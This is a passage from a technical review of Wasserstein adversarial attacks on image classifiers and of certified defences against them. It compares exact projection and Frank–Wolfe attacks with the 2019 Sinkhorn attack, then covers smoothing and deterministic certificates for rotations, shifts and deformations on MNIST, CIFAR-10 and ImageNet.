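$$\mathcal{B}_r(x) = \Big\{x' : W(x,x') \le r,\ \ \sum_i x'_i = \sum_i x_i,\ \ 0 \le x'_i \le 1\Big\} .$$

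Here $x$ and $x'$ are images with ordinary pixel values, and $W$ normalises them before computing the distance. Smoothing certificates remain valid for this ball because they cover every image of the same total mass within the radius, even those with pixels brighter than white.

Read literally, the definition still lets an attacker dim a colour image's red channel and brighten its blue channel by the same total amount without increasing the distance above zero. This is because the definition fixes the sum over the whole image, while the distance normalises each channel separately. Hu and colleagues clearly don't intend this, because they allow intensity to move only within a channel. Fixing the sum of each channel would rule it out.

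To stay inside the corrected ball, they add one multiplier $\phi_j \ge 0$ per pixel to the projected Sinkhorn iteration. A white pixel holds $1/M$ of the intensity in a picture of total mass $M$, so the new updates are

$$\phi_j \leftarrow \max\!\big(0,\ \lambda(w_j - 1/M) - \beta_j\big), \qquad z_j = w_j - \frac{\beta_j+\phi_j}{\lambda} .$$

Whenever $\phi_j$ is positive, substituting it into the second formula gives $z_j = 1/M$, which is exactly white. The extra constraint raised the time for an attack on the MNIST test set from 34 to 78 minutes. Starting each projection from the previous round's multipliers reduced it to 38 minutes.

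### Why the 2019 attack stayed near the original

The entropy term in projected Sinkhorn uses up transport budget on swaps between neighbouring pixels, so the projected image ends up well inside the ball. To measure how far inside, Wu and colleagues took two random 20 by 20 images a Wasserstein distance of 0.797 apart, projected one onto balls around the other, and computed the resulting distances exactly.

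| Projection | Distance after projecting onto radius 0.5 | Distance after projecting onto radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sinkhorn, $\lambda = 1{,}000$ | 0.267 | 0.356 |
| Sinkhorn, $\lambda = 5{,}000$ | 0.402 | 0.498 |
| Sinkhorn, $\lambda = 10{,}000$ | 0.437 | 0.555 |
| Correct answer | 0.500 | 0.797 |

In the last column, the picture is already inside the ball and shouldn't move, but with the 2019 attack's MNIST setting, its distance from the ball's centre shrinks by more than half. A larger $\lambda$ helps, but the calculation broke down numerically at $\lambda = 20{,}000$.

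This error weakens an attack particularly when its steps are small. Each gradient step moves the image slightly away from the original, and the projection then pulls it back further than it had moved. The image therefore stays near the original throughout the search, so the network's accuracy barely falls. Large steps overcome this but make the search erratic.

Hu and colleagues kept the Sinkhorn projection but changed the gradient step. Their step can change a pixel by up to 6% of the image's total intensity, whereas the 2019 step was a tenth of a white pixel, or about 0.1% of the total intensity of an average MNIST digit. They also changed each pixel in proportion to its gradient instead of using only the gradient's sign.

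Keeping the magnitudes of the gradient's entries probably matters more for Wasserstein attacks than for $L_\infty$ attacks. Against a linear classifier, the best Wasserstein attack uses the whole budget on the adjacent pair of pixels whose weights differ most. An attacker who keeps only the signs of the gradient can't identify this pair, because every adjacent pair with opposite signs looks equally good.

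### Exact projection with one unknown price

Wu and colleagues changed what the attacker searches over. Instead of altering the picture and then looking for a transport plan that justifies the change, their attacker alters the plan directly. The attacked picture is the list of column sums of the plan, $z_j = \sum_i \Pi_{ij}$, so the problem becomes

$$\max_{\Pi \ge 0}\ \ell\Big(\sum_i \Pi_{i\cdot},\,y\Big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij} \le r .$$

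After a gradient step, the attacker's matrix $G$ may break the constraints, so the attacker needs to find the nearest plan that satisfies them. The first constraint applies to each row separately. Only the budget links the rows, and a single multiplier $\psi$, which penalises movement, is enough to enforce it.

For a fixed $\psi$, the attacker subtracts $\psi C$ from $G$ and projects each row onto the lists of non-negative numbers that sum to $x_i$. A standard method does this by subtracting the same constant from every entry of the row and replacing negative results with zero, with the constant chosen so that the row sums to $x_i$. The attacker can then tell from the plan's total transport cost whether $\psi$ was too low or too high.

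Suppose a row has one entry for intensity that stays at its pixel and one for intensity that moves to a neighbour, and the two must sum to 1. The gradient step has produced $(0.9, 0.5)$, and the budget allows 0.1 to move. With no penalty on movement, the projected row is $(0.7, 0.3)$, so 0.3 moves, which exceeds the budget. With a penalty of 0.4, the attacker subtracts 0.4 from the second entry before projecting. This gives $(0.9, 0.1)$, which already sums to 1 and meets the budget.

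Bisection finds the price in the general case. The attacker starts with an interval that must contain it, from zero to

$$\frac{2\max_{i,j}|G_{ij}| + \max_i x_i}{\min_{i\ne j} C_{ij}},$$

and tries the midpoint. If the plan costs too much, the price must lie in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. In practice the upper end starts between 2 and 3, so 15 halvings determine the price to about one part in 10,000. Wu and colleagues recommend using the upper end of the final interval, because the plan is then always within budget.

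This method, called dual projection, needed 15 iterations per projection, compared with 80 to 92 for the original Sinkhorn settings on MNIST, and each iteration was five to seven times faster on the graphics card tested. An earlier attempt used Dykstra's algorithm, which projects onto the two constraints in turn, but it converged too slowly.

### Frank–Wolfe, which needs no projection

Their second attack uses the Frank–Wolfe method, an optimisation algorithm from 1956. In each round, the attacker finds the plan in the allowed set that the current gradient favours most, and moves part of the way towards it:

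$$\Pi^{(t+1)} = (1-\eta_t)\,\Pi^{(t)} + \eta_t\,\hat\Pi, \qquad \eta_t = \frac{2}{t+1} .$$

The new plan is a weighted average of two allowed plans. The constraints are linear, so the average satisfies them too, and the attacker never has to project.

Finding $\hat\Pi$ is a linear problem. Let $H_{ij}$ be minus the gradient of the loss at destination pixel $j$. For a given weight $\psi$ on the transport term, the attacker sends all the intensity of pixel $i$ to the destination with the lowest $H_{ij}+\psi C_{ij}$. This rule fails when two destinations tie. Wu and colleagues give an example with two pixels in which the best plan moves half of the intensity. At the correct $\psi$, staying and moving tie, so the rule doesn't determine how much to move. A tiny rounding error can then make it move all of the intensity, which uses twice the budget.

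A small entropy term removes the ties by splitting the intensity smoothly between destinations:

$$\hat\Pi_{ij} = x_i\,\frac{e^{-(H_{ij}+\psi C_{ij})/\gamma}}{\sum_k e^{-(H_{ik}+\psi C_{ik})/\gamma}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.001 .$$

Bisection again finds the Lagrange multiplier. Entropic regularisation is much less harmful here than in projected Sinkhorn, because the error in a linear problem shrinks exponentially as $\gamma$ falls, and a small $\gamma$ doesn't slow the search. Each iteration is two to three times faster than one of dual projection, which makes Frank–Wolfe attractive for adversarial training.

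Neither attack limits pixel brightness during the search. On MNIST at a radius of 0.5, dual projection produced a pixel more than four times as bright as white. Wu and colleagues therefore finish with a slower projection that also caps each pixel at 1, the value of white. After this step, the digits from dual projection were on average 0.445 away from the originals, four times as far as those from the 2019 attack.

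### Different units for colour

Hu and colleagues normalise each colour channel separately, while Levine and Feizi normalise all channels jointly. On CIFAR-10, the same movement of pixel intensity is therefore about three times as large in Hu and colleagues' units. Wu and colleagues, like Levine and Feizi, set their budget as a share of the sum over all channels, so their radii are directly comparable with the certified ones.

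MNIST has only one channel and needs no conversion. The radii below are in each paper's own units.

### Ordinary networks under exact attacks

Wu and colleagues attacked the same ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks as the 2019 paper. The percentages are accuracy under attack, and the "tuned" column shows results for the strongest setting of the 2019 attack that ran without numerical failure.

| Dataset and radius | 2019 attack, original setting | 2019 attack, tuned | Dual projection | Frank–Wolfe |
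|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.5% | 95.2% | 63.4% | 67.5% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 91.2% | 82.3% | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 93.0% | 89.9% | 30.3% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 85.7% | 65.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% |

The comparison favours the 2019 attack because its images skipped the final brightness correction. That correction weakens an attack considerably on MNIST, where many pixels are already white and can't get brighter. Without the correction, dual projection would have reduced accuracy to 42.6% at a radius of 0.1, instead of 63.4%.

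On CIFAR-10, an attack with a radius of 0.001 cut accuracy from almost 95% to 30%. In a picture of average total mass, this radius only lets an attacker move about one and a half full colour values by one pixel. On 100 ImageNet pictures, dual projection at a radius of 0.005 reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 72% to 7%, while the best run of the 2019 attack reduced it only to 38%. These were the first Wasserstein adversarial examples on ImageNet.

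### The 2019 robust networks

The adversarially trained networks of 2019 had looked like the strongest practical defence. Hu and colleagues attacked them again, introducing their two changes to the step one at a time.

| Dataset and radius | 2019 attack | With larger steps | With larger steps and the full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.13 | 94% | 88% | 39% |
| MNIST, 0.26 | 91% | 69% | 8% |
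| MNIST, 0.64 | 83% | 12% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.010 | 82% | 80% | 68% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.049 | 82% | 70% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.098 | 82% | 55% | 20% |

Both changes strengthen the attack. Most of the gain comes from using the full gradient at smaller radii, and from larger steps alone at larger radii.

Attacks that use exact projection are stronger still. Wu and colleagues reduced the released MNIST network's accuracy to 1.1% at a radius of 0.1, whereas the attack by Hu and colleagues left 39% even at 0.13. On CIFAR-10, dual projection reduced accuracy to 42.2% at a joint radius of 0.005, which is about 0.015 in the units Hu and colleagues use. Their attack left 68% at 0.010 (see table) and 58% at 0.020. The entropy term that remains in the Sinkhorn projection is a plausible reason for the difference.

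The adversarially trained MNIST network's 1.1% is far below the 63.4% that the ordinary network scored at the same radius, so training against the weak attack made the network much less robust to a strong one. Wu and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to the attack it was trained against. The same training did help on CIFAR-10, since the ordinary network kept only 3.4% accuracy at a radius of 0.005.

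Accuracy under attack can overstate a network's robustness. Under the Frank–Wolfe attack, the 2019 MNIST network's accuracy was 4.8% at a radius of 0.1 but 39.6% at 0.5. True robust accuracy can't rise with the radius, because the larger ball contains every picture in the smaller one. The rise came from the final brightness correction, which undid much of the attack. Without that correction, accuracy fell steadily to zero as the radius grew.

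### Training against the stronger attacks

Wu and colleagues trained new networks on Frank–Wolfe examples, with a fixed radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.005 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy under the strongest of the three attacks.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Small radius (MNIST 0.1, CIFAR-10 0.001) | Large radius (MNIST 0.5, CIFAR-10 0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained in 2019 | 97.3% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
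| MNIST, trained with Frank–Wolfe | 95.8% | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10, trained in 2019 | 81.7% | 72.4% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with Frank–Wolfe | 82.6% | 76.8% | 56.8% |

The MNIST improvement lowers clean accuracy by about 1.5 points, while the CIFAR-10 improvement does not lower it. Training on MNIST with a radius of 0.4 or 0.5 collapsed.

Hu and colleagues trained their networks with a radius that grew from 0.1 to 10. On MNIST, their network had a clean accuracy of 92.8%. Under their own attack, its accuracy was 81% at a radius of 0.13 and 41% at 0.51. Wu and colleagues' network did better at similar radii, although it appears to have faced the stronger attack.

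Their CIFAR-10 result is harder to believe. Accuracy under attack fell from 84.4% on clean images to 52% at a radius of 0.098 and 43% at 0.20, then stayed at 43% up to a radius of 1.56. An eightfold increase in radius should let an attacker fool the network on at least a few more images. The flat curve suggests the attack had stopped making progress, for example because the gradients had become uninformative. The same network might do much worse against dual projection.

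### How much of the gap was weak attacks?

On the smoothed MNIST classifier, the 2019 attack had a median successful radius of around 1, while the median certified radius was 0.0132. Results on other networks roughly indicate how much a better attack would narrow this gap.

On the ordinary MNIST network, the median successful radius, interpolated from the published accuracies, is 0.45 for the 2019 attack and 0.13 for dual projection, a factor of 3.5. If the same factor applied to the smoothed classifier, its median would fall from 1 to about 0.29, which is 22 times the published certificate and 12 times the certificate from the tighter Laplace bound.

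On the adversarially trained network, the factor is above 13, since the 2019 attack left 71% accuracy at a radius of 1.3 and dual projection left 1% at 0.1. A factor of 13 would leave a gap of three to six times for the smoothed classifier. The smaller factor seems the better guess, because the smoothed classifier was never trained against the weak attack and so could not have overfit to it. With either factor, a gap of about a hundredfold would shrink a lot without any change to the certificate.

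The comparison changes more on CIFAR-10. The headline attack radius of 0.1 is about 450 times the median certified radius of 0.00022, but the ordinary network already loses most of its accuracy at 0.001, only 4.5 times the certified radius. The certificates are small partly because undefended classifiers fail after very small movements of light.

All of this is extrapolation, because nobody appears to have published a test of either strong attack on a smoothed classifier. Levine and Feizi used only the 2019 attack and called for stronger ones. Wu and colleagues tested ordinary and adversarially trained networks, both in their paper and its appendix and in the thesis version, *Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*.

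The test should be easy to run because dual projection and Frank–Wolfe need only a gradient. Averaging the base classifier's gradient over noisy copies, as Levine and Feizi did, would supply one. The attacker could also save most of the computation by counting the 10,000 votes once at the end instead of after every round.

There is almost as little evidence on $L_p$-trained networks. Hu and colleagues show one ImageNet picture on which their attack fools a network trained against $L_2$ changes, but they give no success rate. A more recent paper by Le and colleagues attacks networks trained against $L_\infty$ changes, but its Wasserstein budget limits the average pixel change across a dataset. One CIFAR-100 network with 74% clean accuracy kept 39% accuracy when the limit of 8/255 applied to every picture, and under 2% when it applied only to the average. Neither figure measures robustness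 to attacks that move intensity within a picture.

The 2019 test is therefore still the only evidence that the $L_\infty$-certified CIFAR-10 network keeps 61% accuracy at a radius of 0.1. Its accuracy would probably be lower under a stronger attack, since the network trained specifically against Frank–Wolfe attacks keeps 57% at a radius twenty times smaller. Levine and Feizi could not repeat the original test because the code for the certified network was never released.

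Hu, Swaminathan and colleagues (2020) include the corresponding MNIST network in their code release, *improved_wasserstein*, alongside the attack script and the network that rounds pixels to black or white. They publish no results for either network, although attacking the full MNIST test set takes only about 27 minutes on one graphics card.

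## Guarantees for shifts, rotations and deformations

Wong and colleagues motivated the Wasserstein threat model partly by everyday image changes such as small shifts and rotations. If this reasoning is right, a classifier that resists Wasserstein attacks should also handle these changes better. Hu and colleagues tested this in 2020 and found little benefit. Researchers have had much more success certifying one kind of change at a time, such as every rotation up to 30°.

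### How far away a small rotation is

Hu and colleagues measured a Wasserstein distance of 0.5 for a 5° rotation on MNIST. That is about 38 times the best median certified radius from Wasserstein smoothing, 0.0132, and roughly 9 to 18 times the radii that Wegel and colleagues proved for an ordinary network. The measured shifts may have been smaller than labelled, because a 5% shift of a 28-pixel image is 1.4 pixels, but the average distance for that shift was only about 1.0.

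On CIFAR-10, the distances for shifts, rotations and blurs ranged from 0.8 to 3.7, in units that count each colour channel separately. Dividing by three roughly converts them to the certificate's units. After this conversion, even the smallest distance is about 1,200 times the best median certified radius.

### Does Wasserstein training help anyway?

Adversarial training provides no certificate, but the robustness it gives might still extend to everyday image changes. Hu and colleagues applied fixed shifts, rotations and Gaussian blurs to the test images and compared an ordinary network with one trained against their own attack. Blur widths are in pixels.

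| Change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, Wasserstein-trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, Wasserstein-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 92.8% | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| Shift by 5% | 97.8% | 91.2% | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Shift by 20% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| Rotation by 5° | 98.5% | 91.0% | 91.6% | 82.8% |
| Rotation by 20° | 91.9% | 79.1% | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| Blur, width 3 | 98.6% | 88.0% | 35.1% | 69.5% |
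| Blur, width 5 | 93.1% | 75.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |

Hu and colleagues call blur on CIFAR-10 the only case in which the training was effective, but their results also include a smaller gain for the 20° rotation on CIFAR-10. In the other cases, the trained network mostly does worse than the ordinary one, largely because its clean accuracy is lower. Shifts on CIFAR-10 are a poor test because the ordinary network loses only about one point of accuracy.

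The exception for blur makes some sense because a Wasserstein attacker gains most by exchanging intensity between neighbouring pixels. Training against one should therefore teach a network to rely less on fine detail, which blur removes. MNIST digits have little fine detail, which may be why the benefit doesn't appear there. Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The first of their two explanations for the general failure is that current defences only work at small radii, and that robustness to everyday changes should follow once the radius grows. This is doubtful for the larger changes. At a radius of 1.0, an attacker can move a fifth of a digit's intensity by five pixels. In an average digit, that fifth is equivalent to about 20 white pixels, which is probably enough to turn some 3s into 8s. A classifier that still labelled those images as 3s would be wrong.

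The second explanation is that the Wasserstein ball contains too many kinds of change. Shifts, rotations and blurs move intensity in an orderly pattern, while most of the ball consists of disorderly movements that no camera would produce. Hu and colleagues suggest adding a smoothness condition, for example a limit on the variance of the movements in the transport plan:

$$\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\,\|q_j-q_i\|^2-\Big\|\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\,(q_j-q_i)\Big\|^2,$$

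where $q_i$ is the position of pixel $i$. They point out that this limit isn't convex, so it doesn't fit their projection method. It also favours only shifts. In a shift every bit of intensity moves by the same amount and the variance is zero, but in a rotation about the digit's centre of mass the movements cancel on average, so the second term vanishes and the rotation counts as fully disorderly.

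### Smoothing over the angle

A defence can instead give up on general movements and certify the parameter of one named transformation, such as the angle of a rotation. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, added random noise to the rotation angle instead of the pixels. Their smoothed classifier rotates the picture by many random angles, runs the base classifier on each result and returns the most common label.

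Suppose for now that rotating by $\gamma$ and then by $\beta$ gives exactly the same picture as rotating once by $\beta+\gamma$. An attacker who rotates the picture by $\gamma$ then only shifts the centre of the random angles, and the argument for Gaussian noise applies unchanged. With angles drawn from a bell curve of standard deviation $\sigma$, and a top label with probability at least $p$, the label is safe for every rotation up to

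$$|\gamma| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For $\sigma=30°$ and $p=0.9$ this is 38°, however many pixels change along the way. Wasserstein smoothing relies on the same property of flow plans.

Flow plans add up exactly because they move intensity between whole pixels, whereas a rotated pixel usually lands between grid positions. The software therefore computes each new value as a weighted average of four old ones, a step called bilinear interpolation. This blurs the picture slightly with every rotation, so rotations don't add up exactly. *TSS* gives the example of a picture rotated twice by 15°, which differs slightly from the same picture rotated once by 30°.

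Fischer and colleagues handle the difference by making the base classifier immune to it. They bound the $L_2$ norm of the interpolation error by a number $E$, then smooth the base classifier with Gaussian pixel noise so that no change of size $E$ can alter its answer. This makes two layers of voting, one inside the other. For an MNIST digit they used 200 random angles and 10,000 noisy copies at each angle, or two million runs of the network. They certified 85% of 1,000 MNIST digits for rotations up to 30°, but only 25% of CIFAR-10 pictures. (These are corrected figures, as the version published at the NeurIPS conference had a bug.)

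Interpolation causes a second problem for a deployed classifier, which receives the rotated picture and never sees the original. For a Wasserstein ball, a certificate on the received picture is enough, because the ball is symmetric. This reasoning fails for rotations, because rotating a picture back by the same angle doesn't restore the original. Fischer and colleagues offer two methods for dealing with this. The defender can compute bounds on every original that could have produced the received picture, which is slow and gives loose results, or estimate $E$ on training pictures and accept that the estimate will hold for about 99% of new ones. With the second method, they certified that 91 of 100 MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 30° still had the same label as the original, and that the label was correct.

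### A chain of small balls

*TSS* avoids combining rotations at all. It certifies a whole range of angles for a known picture as follows:

1. Choose several hundred evenly spaced angles in the range and rotate the picture by each.
2. Certify an $L_2$ ball around every rotated picture with ordinary Gaussian smoothing, and note the smallest radius.
3. Bound the $L_2$ distance from any rotation in between to the nearest chosen one. This takes a much finer grid of angles, plus a safety margin based on how fast the distance can change with the angle.
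4. If the bound is smaller than the radius, the balls cover the whole range.

For CIFAR-10, 556 angles with 200 finer steps between neighbours were enough. Only the images at those 556 angles had to go through the smoothed classifier, because the finer steps only require computing pixel differences.

The balls are the same kind of $L_2$ certificate that covers only a tiny fraction of a Wasserstein ball. A chain of small balls can cover all rotations of an image because those rotations lie on a single curve. A Wasserstein ball around an MNIST digit extends in 783 independent directions, so covering it this way would take an astronomical number of balls.

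The tests used 500 images per dataset, and each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. On MNIST, the method certified 97.4% of digits for every rotation up to 50° in either direction. On CIFAR-10, it certified 70.6% of images for rotations up to 10° and 63.6% for rotations up to 30°. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network was only 21.4% accurate when an attacker searched for the worst angle within 30°. Blur is easier to certify than rotation because two Gaussian blurs in a row combine exactly into one stronger Gaussian blur.

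Shifts did more than any other image change to motivate the Wasserstein distance, and a defender can certify a network against whole-pixel shifts without any theory, by testing every one. There are 197 ways to move an image by up to eight pixels, counting only whole-pixel steps and including no movement, so an exact guarantee takes 197 runs of an ordinary network. *TSS* lists a result of 98.8% on MNIST for VeriVis, an earlier method of this kind.

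### Displacement fields

A displacement field gives each pixel its own small vector. The deformed image takes each pixel's value from the point at the tip of its vector, again by interpolation. Displacement fields include shifts and rotations as special cases but are less general than arbitrary movements of intensity.

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) smooths over random deformation fields and certifies against fields up to a given $L_2$ length, measured over all the pixel displacements together. On CIFAR-10, it certified about 60% of images at a length of two pixels. Within that length, an attacker could move one pixel by two places, or all 1,024 pixels together, as a shift does, by only a sixteenth of a pixel each. The Wasserstein certificate has the same weakness, which Alfarra and colleagues describe as a trade-off between how general a family of deformations is and how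 visible the certified ones are.

They also smooth over the parameters of named transformations. For rotations, they certified 96.85% of MNIST digits up to 30° and 91.8% of CIFAR-10 images up to 10°. The CIFAR-10 figure is far above the 70.6% in *TSS*, but they warn that their results aren't directly comparable with *TSS* or with Fischer and colleagues. In their threat model, the attacker changes the angle and the classifier computes each noisy copy from the clean image, so interpolation happens only once. This suits a simulator whose settings an attacker controls, but doesn't cover an image that someone has already rotated and saved.

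#### Deterministic bounds

*Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2021) certifies ordinary networks against displacement fields, without voting. It limits each pixel's displacement to at most $\delta$ pixels in each direction. For greyscale images, this makes the intervals on pixel values exact, because every pixel can reach its extreme independently. In a Wasserstein ball, the pixels share one budget, so the same intervals are too loose to be useful.

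Within a square between four pixels, the interpolated value has the form $A+Bv+Cw+Dvw$, which is linear in each of the coordinates $v$ and $w$ when the other is fixed. The largest and smallest values therefore occur at corners of the region the arrow can reach, so the program can find the interval by checking only those corners.

If each pixel's arrow is chosen independently, the picture can break into unnatural fragments, so Ruoss and colleagues add a smoothness limit, requiring neighbouring arrows to differ by at most $\gamma$ in each direction. A verifier given only pixel intervals can't use this limit, so they also bound each pixel's value above and below by linear functions of its arrow.

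A toy example in the paper shows the effect. Two neighbouring pixels have values $x_0$ and $x_1$, and the correct label leads by at least $x_1-x_0-0.125$. Let $v$ and $w$ be their horizontal displacements, each at most 0.5. The linear bounds are $x_0\le 0.125+0.25v$ and $x_1\ge 0.5+0.5w$, so the lead is at least

$$0.25+0.5w-0.25v .$$

If the arrows are independent, the worst case is $v=0.5$ and $w=-0.5$, where the bound is $-0.125$ and the proof fails. With $\gamma=0.25$, neighbouring arrows can't differ that much, so the worst case becomes $v=-0.25$ and $w=-0.5$, where the bound is $0.0625$ and the proof succeeds.

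Ruoss and colleagues tested 100 random pictures from each dataset at $\delta=0.4$. Tightening the smoothness limit to 0.001 raised the share of certified pictures from 6% to 77% for an MNIST network and from 38% to 69% for a CIFAR-10 network. The MNIST figures come from a fast, approximate verifier. A slower, more precise one certified 89% of the same digits with no smoothness limit. Much of the MNIST gain therefore comes from the fast verifier's imprecision.

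The limit of 0.001 is also very strict. Opposite corners of an MNIST picture are 54 steps apart, so their arrows can differ by at most 0.054 pixels in each direction. At this limit, the guarantee covers little more than uniform shifts of less than half a pixel. Even so, a shift of 0.4 pixels has a Wasserstein distance of 0.4, about 30 times the best median radius from Wasserstein smoothing.

Ruoss and colleagues advise using specialised methods for rotations, because pixels far from the centre move too far. At $\delta=0.4$, an MNIST digit can rotate only about 1.7° before exceeding the displacement limit. They also cite a singularity at the centre of rotation, but the obstacle is the displacement at the edges, because in a small rotation the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ by roughly the rotation angle in radians everywhere in the image.

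### Rotations in under a second

Specialised verifiers have improved a lot. The strongest deterministic results of 2026 come from Super-DeepG, which Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues developed at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and describe in *Certified geometric robustness* (2026). The tool splits the range of rotation angles into short intervals. On each interval, it bounds every pixel's value between two linear functions of the angle. It fits these functions to a few sampled rotations, then shifts them outward far enough to hold for every angle in the interval. A standard verifier then carries the bounds through the network. Because the bounds for all pixels depend on the same angle, the verifier does not have to cover images in which pixels rotate by different amounts.

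Of the first 100 MNIST test digits, the tool certified all 98 that the network labelled correctly, for every rotation up to 30°. It took 0.40 seconds per digit, compared with 211 seconds for its predecessor, DeepG. On CIFAR-10, the network labelled 74 of the first 100 pictures correctly, and the tool certified 65 of those for rotations up to 10°. This took 1.90 seconds per picture instead of about 40 minutes. In a larger test on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, with a network trained for this kind of verification, the tool certified 63.1%. Larger problems remain hard, and on TinyImageNet, a benchmark with 200 classes, it certified only 18% of pictures for rotations up to 5°.

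*TSS* certified 70.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 10° with a smoothed classifier, slightly more than Super-DeepG, but the two used different networks and test pictures. Super-DeepG's guarantees hold with certainty, and its deployed network runs once per picture.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach from rotations within the image plane to camera movements. When the camera turns or moves, the appearance of a flat object such as a traffic sign or a runway changes according to a known formula, which the paper uses to derive pixel bounds. The method assumes a known lens and an unobstructed view. Tests on standard benchmark networks exposed systematic weaknesses to changes of perspective.

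### General or specific?

The guarantees hardly overlap. For a digit of average total mass, the table shows which changes each of three certificates is meant to cover: a Wasserstein certificate at the best median radius, a certificate for rotations up to 30°, and one for displacements up to 0.4 pixels.

| Change | Wasserstein, 0.0132 | Rotation, 30° | Displacement, 0.4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 20° | No | Yes | No |
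| Rotation by 1° | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shift by 0.4 pixels | No | No | Yes |
| One white pixel's intensity moves one step | Yes | No | No |
| Rotation by 20°, with one pixel slightly brighter | No | No | No |

For a camera on an aircraft or a car, certificates for specific transformations are clearly more useful than the Wasserstein certificate. An engineer can work out how far the camera may tilt and ask for a proof that covers that range. The guarantees are easy to understand, such as "every rotation up to 10°", and they cover visible changes that are too large for the Wasserstein certificate.

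An attacker who can edit the image file has no reason to stick to rotations. On CIFAR-10, moving about one and a half colour values by one pixel fools an ordinary network on most pictures, and a rotation certificate doesn't rule out that attack. A Wasserstein certificate covers every movement of intensity within its radius. It also applies directly to a received picture, whereas most transformation certificates need the original.

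#### Between the two

Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, try to avoid specifying transformations in advance. They find the 500 pictures most similar to the one under test, measure how these vary, and shape the noise to match. The certified region is an ellipsoid that is long in directions where similar pictures differ a lot. On 100 photographs of faces, at a noise setting of 0.5, their classifier's certified accuracy at recognising smiles was 92%, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing.

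The comparison is less favourable than it looks because the two methods add different amounts of noise at the same setting. The ellipsoid also has zero width in directions where the 500 pictures don't vary, so a change to a single pixel will usually fall outside it. Finally, the proof assumes that the shape of the noise stays fixed when the attacker alters the picture. A deployed classifier would base the noise on the altered picture's neighbours, so the noise could be different, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

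A more direct compromise is to certify against a named transformation combined with a small arbitrary change. *TSS* certified 64.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures against rotations up to 10° combined with brightness changes up to 10% and any further $L_2$ change up to 0.05. By the conversion rule, the $L_2$ bound covers a Wasserstein radius of about 0.000024 around each rotated picture, roughly a ninth of the median radius from Wasserstein smoothing.

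Replacing the $L_2$ balls in the chain with Wasserstein balls might give a better combination, though nobody appears to have tried it. On MNIST, each degree of rotation adds about 0.1 to the Wasserstein distance, so a ball of radius 0.0132 covers a range of about a quarter of a degree. About 230 balls would cover all rotations up to 30° in either direction, but they would have to be closer together to leave room for a further attack at each angle. The defender would also need to train the base classifier on rotated digits, correct for small changes in total mass caused by interpolation, and prove a bound on the distance between neighbouring angles.
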